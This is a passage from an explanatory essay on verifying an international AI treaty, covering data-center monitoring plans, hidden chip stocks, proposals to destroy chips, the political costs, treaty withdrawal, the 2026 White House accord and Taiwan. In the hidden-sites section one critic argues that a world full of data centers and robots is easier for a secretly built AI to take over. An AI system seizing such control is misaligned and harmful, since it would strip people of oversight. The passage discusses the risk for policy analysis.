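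Plan A's replay computers raise a similar worry, since they could leak the host's methods and its customers' questions to the verifier. Leaked methods would matter less under the full plan, because most of them would be public anyway. Customers' questions could still leak, however, and the methods would still need protection if a government adopted the monitoring without the openness.

Amodo favors agreeing on a short list of claims and withholding everything else, including weights, training data and test questions. A host would find this much easier to accept, but a rival would have to take more on trust as the list got shorter, particularly about weights the host had copied before the monitoring began.

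### Hidden sites and the case for destroying chips

*Additional research for Plan A* treats the plan's 98.5% figure as unsettled. It reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed avoiding the problem by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that make chipmaking equipment. The critic estimated that rebuilding these and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. The project's side replied that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a state little advantage in a world full of data centers but might give it a large one in a world without them. The critic answered that a world full of data centers and robots is also easier for a secretly built AI to take over.

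Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning chips too. They agree that it could give other states a decade or more to respond if one cheated, but they prefer to keep existing AI services running and think inspectors can track the chips. The critic has a point about custody of weights, because destroying chips would make every stray copy less useful, including copies no inspector could find, and neither guarded-site design does that as thoroughly.

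### The political price

The draft treaty's authors accept that it would make the United States lose its lead in AI, restrict some research and hurt financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices, but concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to make them. They respond to the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

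Plan A would require less, but its critics still expect a stock market crash when the pause begins. One of them also doubts that government agencies could keep up with disputes over which new methods to allow, and thinks physical objects like chips and factories are much easier to regulate. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the fear of a surveillance state with a guess that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year.

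A host also has to consider what happens when the deal ends. Alexander expects it to end eventually, as New START and the Iran nuclear deal did, so Plan A is meant to finish its work within a decade or two. The draft treaty would require a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving. North Korea ended its inspections in about ten days, and a government determined to leave might act just as quickly. It would then still have its chips, its weights and whatever its inspectors had learned in the other country.

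### What governments have agreed so far

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House wants minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of these steps gives a foreign government access to a data center. The auditors' records could eventually help a verifier, but a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on an auditor hired by the American company under audit.

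Scher and colleagues point to a 2024 agreement between the two governments that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Both governments can comply with it without letting anyone into a data center.

Inspection is far off in their suggested route to a full treaty. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin research on verification. Next they would exchange confidential lists of data centers and their most important AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms, and give notice of large training runs. They would not test ways of checking what each other's chips were doing until the third stage.

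Taiwan would need its own arrangement, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize its government. A three-way agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA offers a useful precedent. Under it, the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
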